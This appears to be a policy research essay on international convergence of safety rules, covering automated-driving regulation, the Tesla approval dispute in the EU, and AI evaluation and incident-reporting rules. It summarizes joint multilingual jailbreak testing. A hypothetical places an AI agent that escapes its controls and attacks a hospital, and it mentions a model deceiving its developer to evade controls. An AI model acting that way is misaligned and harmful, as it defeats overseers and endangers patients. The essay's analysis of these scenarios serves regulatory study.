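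The manufacturer of a driverless taxi first defines where and in what conditions the taxi will operate, for example in one city, including at night in the rain. It might then claim that the taxi will stop for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. To support that claim, it could simulate thousands of such encounters, repeat some on a wet track with a dummy, and compare the results to check the simulation. If taxis in service brake too late for people with umbrellas, the company has to investigate and revise its case.

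The draft global regulation requires an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to a UN announcement relayed in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). But Sidley found no numerical performance limits in the draft. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to the UN's record of its March 2026 session, reprinted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

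The wording "competent and careful" probably made agreement easier because it doesn't force anyone to redesign a car. NHTSA and its European counterparts could argue for years about how wide the dim strip in a headlight beam should be, because that number determines which headlights pass. But with such general wording, two authorities can read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, as the FDA and the European committee did with aducanumab.

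UN working groups are trying to reduce that risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft guide to help authorities apply the rules in the same way. The draft was due for further revision in September 2026. According to a GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary, one working group's unfinished work includes a review of the provisions on mutual recognition.

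### One text under two agreements

On 24 June 2026, governments at WP.29 adopted identical requirements for self-driving cars in two separate votes, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, which carries an AFP report. The first vote adopted them as a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement, and the second as a global technical regulation (GTR) under the 1998 Agreement. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on the UN Regulation, all in favour. Thirteen parties, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the GTR.

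The second vote was harder to win in one respect, because a GTR needs consensus among the parties voting, whereas a qualified majority can adopt a UN Regulation (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2026). The United States could have blocked the GTR, but at an earlier session in January its representative had called the work useful for industry and consumers.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless "more than one-fifth of the Contracting Parties" object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking it would take at least 13 objections by about 30 January 2027. News reports in June, such as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), gave a timeline of about one month, which was too short for this regulation.

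| Market | Agreement it will mainly use | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 1958 | Publish the regulation and apply it within EU type approval |
| Japan, Britain | 1958 | Apply it once in force, unless they opt out |
| United States, Canada | 1998 | Consider it through their own rule-making |
| China | 1998 | Approve a compulsory national standard |

One approval of the driving system will be valid in every country that applies the UN Regulation. In January, Switzerland asked whether authorities receiving another country's approval would also have the powers that the draft gives to approval authorities. Britain's representative replied that only the authority granting the approval has them. A receiving authority will therefore depend on a foreign authority's assessment of the safety case, much as EASA depended on the FAA for the 737 MAX.

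An approval doesn't let a car drive itself on every road, because traffic law and permits for taxi services remain national or local matters. The carmakers' association OICA welcomed how the text bridges the two agreements but told WP.29 in March that countries still need to harmonize their rules on using the technology.

China's rules will go further than the GTR. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has finished drafting a compulsory standard that covers the core of the GTR. The standard adds test scenarios and more detailed requirements, both for cars whose driver must take over on request and for cars that need no driver within set limits. A manufacturer could probably reuse much of its European safety case but would have to run extra tests.

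US law still requires safety standards to be objective, and a safety case depends on judgement. Sidley concluded that the United States "almost certainly will not" put the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA has asked the public about conflicts with existing American standards, and plans its own tests of driving ability that are objective, practicable and repeatable. In June it also proposed removing an older obstacle, the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported.

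The lack of an American rule doesn't keep European self-driving cars out, because the United States has no federal approval process for such systems. A manufacturer can certify that its car meets the existing standards and then comply with state laws. European and American requirements could still diverge once NHTSA writes its own tests. *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, predicts that companies will validate a single system for Europe, North America and Asia at once. That is plausible for countries that apply the UN Regulation but optimistic for the others.

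### Tesla's driver assistance

A dispute within the EU over Tesla Assisted Driving suggests that shared law doesn't remove the problem of trust. The system, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The new UN rules for automated driving don't cover it because the driver remains responsible.

EU law lets one member state provisionally approve a technology that existing rules don't allow, if the manufacturer shows at least equivalent safety. The approval is valid only in that country, although others may accept it. It becomes valid across the EU only if the Commission authorizes it after a vote by member states. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

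The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's assisted-driving system in April 2026. Nearly a dozen countries followed (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The EU member states' committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. The draft agenda for that meeting includes a possible vote.

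EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Prior (2026) counted 12 supporters in late November, after Italy endorsed the proposal. It had gained support in October from Germany, which has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, when the German transport minister backed fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

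One disagreement was about speeding. Tesla's FSD system could exceed a speed limit by up to 50 percent until RDW approved a cap of 10 percent, which lowers the maximum on a 50 km/h street from 75 to 55 km/h. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported the change in November. The Commission still wanted further safety changes in early December, according to *Tesla FSD* (Matta, 2026).

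ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that an unelected committee could decide behind closed doors on the basis of one national approval. The committee represents elected governments, so the objection that it is unelected is rather weak. The objection to secrecy is stronger, because outside researchers can't check a finding of equivalent safety without seeing the evidence.

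All the countries in this dispute use type approval and answer to the same court, and they have recognized each other's ordinary car approvals for decades. They disagree about this approval because it rests on one authority's judgement about a new technology rather than on an agreed test. Similar disputes could arise when countries first have to decide whether to recognize foreign approvals based on safety cases.

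### Comparing the cases

The table below compares the cases on seven factors. The entries mainly describe relations between the United States and Europe, and some are debatable. "Own regulator" means the public would mostly blame the authority that let the product into its market.

| Case | What is shared | Installed base | Form of proof | Who gains from the split | Who gets the blame | National rules first? | Does the product cross borders in use? | Forum |
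|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Some rules | Moderate | Different | Few firms | Own regulator | Yes | Rarely across the Atlantic | UN treaty body |
| Plugs and wiring | Very little | Very large | Varies locally | Few firms | Local authorities | Yes | No | Voluntary standards body |
| Appliance approvals | Test reports | Small | Different | Testing laboratories | Own regulator | Yes | Sometimes | Standards body, trade agreement |
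| Medical devices | Guidance, some audits | Small | Partly similar | Perhaps some assessors | Own regulator | Yes | Only with patients | Advisory groups |
| Medicines | Test methods, files, inspections | Small | Similar | Few firms | Own regulator | Yes | Only with patients | Regulators and industry |
| Aircraft | Standards, most findings | Large | Similar | Few firms | Mainly the certifying authority | Partly | Daily | UN treaty body, bilateral agreement |
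| Automated driving | Common text | Small | Different | Few firms | Not yet known | Partly | Rarely across the Atlantic | UN treaty body |

#### Factors that do not separate them

The large number of sockets already installed largely explains why plug standards still differ between countries, but long-lived equipment doesn't always prevent convergence. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, yet aviation rules converged, partly because new requirements usually apply only to new designs. Old and new airliners can use the same runway, whereas a new type of plug won't fit an old socket.

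Safety rules can converge even where countries already have their own. Countries had strict medicines laws for decades before ICH agreed on a common application dossier. Starting early probably helped the rules for automated driving converge, because few regulators already had their own, but the rules for adaptive headlights diverged even though that technology was also new.

Few companies clearly profit from differences in safety rules, either where the rules converged or where they didn't. Testing laboratories are the main exception. Rules can therefore fail to converge even without a lobby defending the differences.

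A forum's legal status is also a poor predictor of whether rules converge. WP.29 produced both the common text for automated driving and the long stalemate over ordinary cars. ICH began as a conference without a treaty, yet achieved more than many treaty bodies. What each forum asked governments to give up seems to have mattered more than its legal status.

#### Factors that help to explain the difference

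The type of proof required distinguishes the cases better. Medicines and aircraft need approval before sale on both sides of the Atlantic, so each authority has a foreign decision or inspection it can use. For cars and appliances, one side requires approval and the other accepts the maker's own declaration of compliance. This difference makes mutual recognition much harder, but it doesn't prevent a common text, as automated driving shows. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement without issuing type approvals.

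The risk of blame seems to limit how far regulators converge. The FDA shares test methods and inspections for medicines but keeps the final decision, for which Congress and the public would hold it responsible. After the 737 MAX crashes, much of the criticism fell on the FAA and Boeing, and fairly little on the authorities that had relied on them. An authority therefore risks less blame when it relies on others. But this reliance may also affect who gets blamed, since people are more likely to blame the certifying authority when everyone knows that others depend on it.

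Aircraft are the only products here that must cross borders to do their job. If governments refused one another's certificates, international flights would stop, so governments had a strong reason to agree early. Safety rules for medicines converged without this pressure, so it can't be necessary for convergence.

The closest comparison to ICH is the Global Harmonization Task Force for medical devices. Both brought regulators and manufacturers together in the early 1990s. ICH's common file became the normal format for drug approval applications, and the EU and Japan made it compulsory in 2003. The Task Force's guidance remained optional and had less effect.

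Two differences probably explain much of this. On both sides, public authorities judge new medicines, whereas private notified bodies certify European devices. Medicines also go through a similar sequence of laboratory, animal and human studies, so a common file is much easier to design for them than for devices, which range from bandages to pacemakers.

#### What seven cases can prove

The table has only seven cases, but the seven factors could combine in 128 ways if each could only be present or absent, so many different theories would fit the table equally well. The cases also overlap, because the same American and European governments appear in all of them and WP.29 appears twice. They are also famous successes and failures, which may differ from the many products that attract no attention.

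Whether safety rules have converged depends on the goal. Harmonization of medicine rules has succeeded if the goal is one set of trials, but not if it is one approval. Automated driving has a common text, but no authority has yet had to accept a foreign approval under it.

Safety rules for medicines converged after countries had written their own, so existing national rules don't always prevent convergence. Rules for aircraft converged even though aircraft stay in service for a long time, so long-lived equipment doesn't always keep rules apart. But we can't tell from these few cases how much a shared form of proof or a different division of blame would have helped with cars.

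The 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community gives better evidence of what causes convergence, because the same two governments signed all its annexes. The annex on radio interference worked and the electrical one failed, probably in part because the American agencies had different legal powers. The annex on medicine factories also allows a comparison over time, since it worked only after Congress had changed the law and the two sides had spent years checking each other's inspectors. Those two changes came close together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

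## How far apart are AI safety and evaluation rules now?

Rules for advanced AI are much newer than rules for cars, wiring or hip implants. Most of the laws aimed at the largest AI developers date from 2024 or later, and some had not taken effect by December 2026. The EU and several American states already have fairly similar requirements for these developers, such as a written plan for managing severe risks and reports of serious incidents. China's requirements are rather different. None of these jurisdictions accepts another's safety tests in place of its own, and outside China the law rarely specifies which tests a model has to pass.

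One reason is that AI models are hard to test. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A laboratory that repeatedly measures the current leaking from a kettle gets nearly the same figure each time. But a language model, which writes text by predicting likely next words, may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Korean, or give two different answers to the same question.

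### The EU's late standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or works as a safety component in a medical device. For these systems, the law sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards, much as the EU does for electrical goods. A developer that follows a harmonized standard, meaning one the Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law.

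In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one, which was August 2025 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) and August 2026 according to a presentation by the Council of the EU. The EU then postponed the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU cites the delayed standards among its reasons in the amending regulation.

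By October 2026 the Commission had listed one standard, EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers a developer's quality management system, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. It doesn't set a test that the AI system itself must pass. The standards for risk management and logging (keeping records of what a system does) were still drafts when CEN and CENELEC sent them out for comment in May 2026.

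The new dates leave developers little time to apply the logging standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists it for publication on 30 May 2027. Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, about three months later. If the logging standard takes as long to gain legal effect after publication, developers will have about three months to apply it before the duties begin.

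CEN and CENELEC have changed their procedure to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in public consultation. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so developers may have to build to a text that the committee is already revising. The law firm CMS reports that some drafters expected serious harm to standardization, and that critics thought a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked for more openness about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

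All 27 EU member states share the AI Act. They still lack a common technical standard because the experts haven't finished writing it, not because any government refuses to adopt it.

### A code in place of standards

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

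The Commission hasn't requested any harmonized standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show their compliance in some other way. Signing helps a company show compliance, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonized standard brings a legal presumption of conformity.

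The code leaves plenty to interpretation. One commitment requires companies to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published an entire report on what this means, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a checklist for dividing the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

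Developers also mostly assess their own compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. The EU's approach to AI is closer to the self-certification the US uses for cars than to the EU's own type approval for cars.

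### Federal promises and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and a Lawfare analysis in October 2026 called the overall result a licensing system in practice. The administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November, according to The Information. Without those details, other governments can't align their tests with American ones.

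A second federal arrangement, the White House accord of September 2026, consists of voluntary company commitments. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard.

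In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act applies similar duties from 1 January 2027. An Illinois law takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

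These state laws mostly require a company to describe its safety practices and follow them. They don't prohibit a company from releasing a model that scores above a set limit on a test of, for example, hacking ability. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own published promises, but this holds developers that promise less to a weaker standard.

### China's numerical tests

China has regulated chatbots mainly by controlling what they say. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering them to the public. Under a technical document from February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the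 questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless ones.

China later turned these requirements into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register its service has good reason to follow it. The risks it lists include discrimination, privacy violations and breaches of "core socialist values". An American safety framework about biological weapons and loss of control would cover little of what a Chinese official has to check.

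China has no general AI law. In November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

| | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York | China, public chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Pass content tests and register |
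| Fixed pass mark | No | No | Yes |
| Who normally tests | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Developer | Developer or a hired assessor |
| Government approval before release | No | No | In effect, yes |

### Common texts that leave out the hard parts

Jurisdictions already have many documents they could harmonize around. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 standards related to AI. The best known is probably ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which describes how an organization that makes or uses AI should assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. Private auditors can certify that an organization meets the standard.

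China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. Europe wrote EN 18286 instead, because the international standard lets an organization set its own objectives, while the AI Act requires protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. For medical devices, by contrast, the FDA replaced most of its own quality rules with the international standard ISO 13485. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can still probably reuse many of its procedures in Europe. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor EN 18286 sets a numerical score that a model has to reach.

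Governments have a separate forum for testing methods, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains that the American institute takes part partly to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim makes a text shared with China less likely, even if engineers agree on the technical content.

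In February 2026 the members listed eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should have clear objectives and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They had not settled how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it, or how much to publish when a test might help criminals.

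The network completed its first joint guidance that July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on American draft guidance, covers tests that a computer grades automatically. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring rules for every model, but not necessarily the same prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It leaves out:

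- tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of how much a model helps people complete a task
- the interpretation of results

This is a sensible place to start, but most of the disputed questions are on that list. Two institutes could follow the guidance exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next.

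### What the joint tests found

The network has also tested models jointly. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024 on a model from Meta. Two larger exercises followed in 2025, one covering cybersecurity as well as safety in ten languages, and the other covering agents. For the tests in the table below, the institutes picked models with different designs so that they could compare them. They mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the results are better evidence about evaluation than about the models.

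| | Conversations, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average pass rate of the two models | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

#### Languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation test. The institutes translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts through two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

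Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but every language scored within about 10 to 15 percent of English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. But on privacy, English scored about 8 percent below the best other language for one model and about 14 percent below for the other.

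The right answer to a prompt sometimes depended on the country. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid. Translation alone therefore doesn't give two countries a common test, because they may also need different answer keys.

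*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent pattern between languages in the agent test. The sample of 156 tasks was too small to reveal modest differences, because at a pass rate of 40 percent the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Translation errors added more noise, for example when translators changed a name in a task but not in the software tool that the agent had to use.

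The low pass rates for agents also need careful interpretation, because they partly reflect trouble completing tasks rather than unsafe behavior. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but it failed some harmless tasks if it refused or couldn't operate its tools. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. A more capable agent could therefore score better on these tasks without having better safeguards.

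#### Who does the scoring

People can't read every answer in a large evaluation, so institutes often use a second AI model as a judge. In the conversation test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. When a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the tested model listed the practical requirements and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

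Agents' behavior was even harder to judge. One AI judge in that exercise disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

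Disagreements like these could decide whether a model passes. Suppose two authorities use the same test, require a pass rate of at least 50 percent, and grade the same 100 transcripts. Human annotators in country A pass 45 of them. An AI judge in country B grades 20 of them differently, passing 15 that the annotators failed and failing 5 that they passed. Its total is 45 + 15 − 5 = 55, so the model fails in A and passes in B.

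Seah and colleagues report that human annotators also disagreed with one another over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Countries' privacy laws could reasonably differ on this question.

#### Settings

Institutes in Britain, Australia and the EU also tested two models on hacking puzzles, varying one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of puzzles mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench, a professional-level set, than on the easier Intercode.

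Letting agents process more text hardly helped either. Evaluators limit this text by the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate. The models tested were openly available and dated from 2025 or earlier. A newer model that can work productively for hours may gain much more from a higher limit, so regulators shouldn't treat this finding as permanent.

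How evaluators count repeated attempts could matter more than any of these settings. Each model tried every puzzle ten times, and about half the Intercode puzzles had both successes and failures. If a model's average score on a puzzle is 20 percent, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant, but a regulator worried about a criminal who can try again may prefer the chance of at least one success.

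#### Who ran the tests

A country can take part in a joint test without accepting another country's result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The published records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them.

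The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Their limited role still matters for recognition, because an authority that has never run a test is poorly placed to check another authority's test. The AI judges were also least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the scoring. For instance, the agent test included Hindi and Telugu, although India isn't a member of the network.

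The United States didn't take part in the agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. The joint work so far resembles the early training under the 1998 device annex more than the shared factory audits that came later. The institutes have learned how their methods differ, but no law lets a developer use one institute's results to satisfy another's government.

### One incident, three reports

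Suppose an American developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has escaped its controls and attacked the computers of a hospital group with sites in California, New York and France. The attack delayed treatment, and a patient died as a result. The developer has signed the EU code, and its model is large enough to fall under all three sets of rules.

| | California | New York | EU |
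|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it reportable | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Much the same | A death, or a serious cyberattack involving the model |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for the cyberattack, 10 for the death |
| Latest date | 16 March | 4 March | 6 March |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

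The developer can investigate once and send a version of the same report to all three. But each deadline has exceptions. California requires a warning within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows only two days if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The EU deadlines come from the code, not the AI Act. The Act only requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the code has no fixed deadline.

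If the hospital restores its systems and nobody is hurt, the EU code still calls for a report of a serious cyberattack within five days. California's rule on loss of control no longer applies, because it requires death or injury. The developer might still have to report to California if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Otherwise, California officials might never learn of an attack that was reported to EU officials. The definitions therefore matter more than the deadlines, because a company can meet every deadline by working to the shortest one.

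California's law includes a form of one-way recognition. The state may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is roughly as strict or stricter. The law has no such provision for reports made to New York or the EU.

The European Commission has evidently not learned everything it wants to know from reporting. According to Uuk, in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

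### Which differences require another test?

Many of the differences between the EU's rules and those of the American states are matters of wording. A company may have to call its plan a "safety and security framework" in the EU and a "frontier AI framework" in California, and arrange the contents differently. These differences add legal costs, but they don't require anyone to retrain a model or build a new safeguard.

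A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Its developer would have to evaluate it for systemic risk under the EU's rules but would have no frontier duties in California. This difference will hardly affect the largest developers, since their best models are above both thresholds.

Other differences do require more testing. The EU code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers much of the first three but has no separate category for manipulation. A developer that had prepared only for California would therefore need to add evaluations for manipulation, probably with human participants. Under the EU code, independent outside evaluators should also generally test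 a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. California only asks a developer to disclose how much it used outside evaluators.

China's rules could require different safeguards as well as different tests. A model tuned to discuss politics freely in Europe would probably fail the Chinese refusal test, and one tuned to pass it would frustrate many European users. Neither setting is stricter overall, so a company can't serve both markets by choosing the stricter one. It can instead add filters or train a separate version for China. Few American developers need to do this at present, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. The work falls mainly on Chinese developers that also sell abroad.

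Labels for AI-generated content are a smaller example. China has required visible labels and hidden markings in many cases since September 2025. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to make generated content detectable by machines, and from 2 December 2026 this requirement covers certain systems that were already on the market. If China and the EU specify incompatible formats, companies operating in both places will have to support two formats, although adding a second marking to an image is much easier than redesigning a car.

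A large developer can use mostly the same model, the same safeguards and many of the same evaluations in the EU and California, largely because neither specifies exactly how to run an evaluation or what score is good enough.

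## What do the older cases predict for AI evaluation and safety standards?

Regulators will probably specify AI evaluations in more detail over the next few years, and different jurisdictions could choose different tests and pass marks. The seven factors from the comparison of cars, plugs, medicines and aircraft give some idea of how likely this divergence is.

In the older cases, regulators shared test methods and evidence much more readily than final decisions, so predicting which parts of AI evaluation will converge is more useful than predicting whether the rules as a whole will. The predictions below rest on only a few cases. "High" confidence means about four chances in five, "moderate" about two in three, and "low" only slightly better than even.

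| Factor | Prediction to the end of 2029 | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | The cost of replacing equipment keeps no important AI test separate | High | A regulator rejects a common test mainly because of that cost |
| Who gains from the split | The largest developers lobby for common tests | Moderate | They campaign to keep separate national tests |
| Does the product cross borders in use? | Leading developers sell mostly the same models in the US and the EU | Moderate | Several sell models with different safeguards there |
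| National rules first? | The EU, California and New York keep different incident reports and deadlines | Moderate | One report with one deadline satisfies all three |
| Who gets the blame | The US and the EU each keep the final say over dangerous models | High | Either accepts the other's decision in place of its own |
| Form of proof | Governments agree on how to run tests before they agree on pass marks | Moderate | The US and the EU set the same pass mark while their methods still differ |
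| Forum | The existing network of government institutes produces more common tests than any new treaty body | Low | A treaty body produces common tests that governments use |

### Why agreement may be easier than it was for cars

An institute can change its tests without requiring anyone to rewire a house, and it can run the old and new versions side by side. The main drawback is that it can no longer compare new scores with old ones. But capability tests soon need replacing anyway, because models quickly learn to solve nearly all the tasks. The evaluation organization METR had to add longer tasks to its test suite because people could finish most of the original ones in eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a test needs replacing, institutes can choose a common successor, though they may also choose different ones.

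Few companies develop the most advanced AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A small industry is easier to consult, and these developers have a strong interest in avoiding repeated tests that delay a release. But industry support isn't enough. Ford, General Motors and their foreign competitors all asked for closer alignment of car headlight standards, and NHTSA still refused.

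An AI model also crosses borders more easily than a car. A server in Oregon can answer a question from Oslo within seconds, so the same model, like an airliner, is used in many countries at once. But the pressure to agree on standards is weaker than in aviation, because a developer can block one country and keep operating elsewhere, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with China.

An AI model can harm a country that has banned it, for example if someone abroad uses it to attack the country's hospitals. An unsafe American car, by contrast, endangers Europeans only after somebody ships it to Europe. Governments therefore have a reason, which car regulators never had, to care about one another's AI tests.

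### What could keep the rules apart

The medicines case showed that countries can agree on standards despite existing national laws. Those laws slow agreement, though, because legislators have to change any definition or deadline set in statute. New laws are still coming. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for six duties on frontier AI companies and a regulator that could penalize them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Trade law may do little to align such rules, because the WTO's duty to use international standards applies to goods, and it is unsettled how far that duty covers a model that customers use over the internet.

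The organizations that test models could also defend their own methods. Private evaluators may sell tests that a common standard would replace, and a government institute may trust the tests its own staff wrote. American electrical laboratories had a similar interest in compulsory testing. The government institutes have shown little sign of defending their own methods so far, since they have published joint guidance.

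Blame is probably a more serious obstacle. If a model cleared by a foreign institute helped someone carry out a deadly attack, voters would ask why their own government had allowed the model in. The United States and the EU can afford to do their own tests and have strong reasons to decide for themselves. Smaller countries can't test every model, so they are more likely to rely on a foreign institute's results without asking for anything in return, as South Korea did with cars built to American standards.

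### When a test needs an examiner

The dispute over adaptive headlights is the closest parallel to AI evaluation. NHTSA wanted light-meter readings instead of a European engineer's opinion, because American manufacturers certify their own cars.

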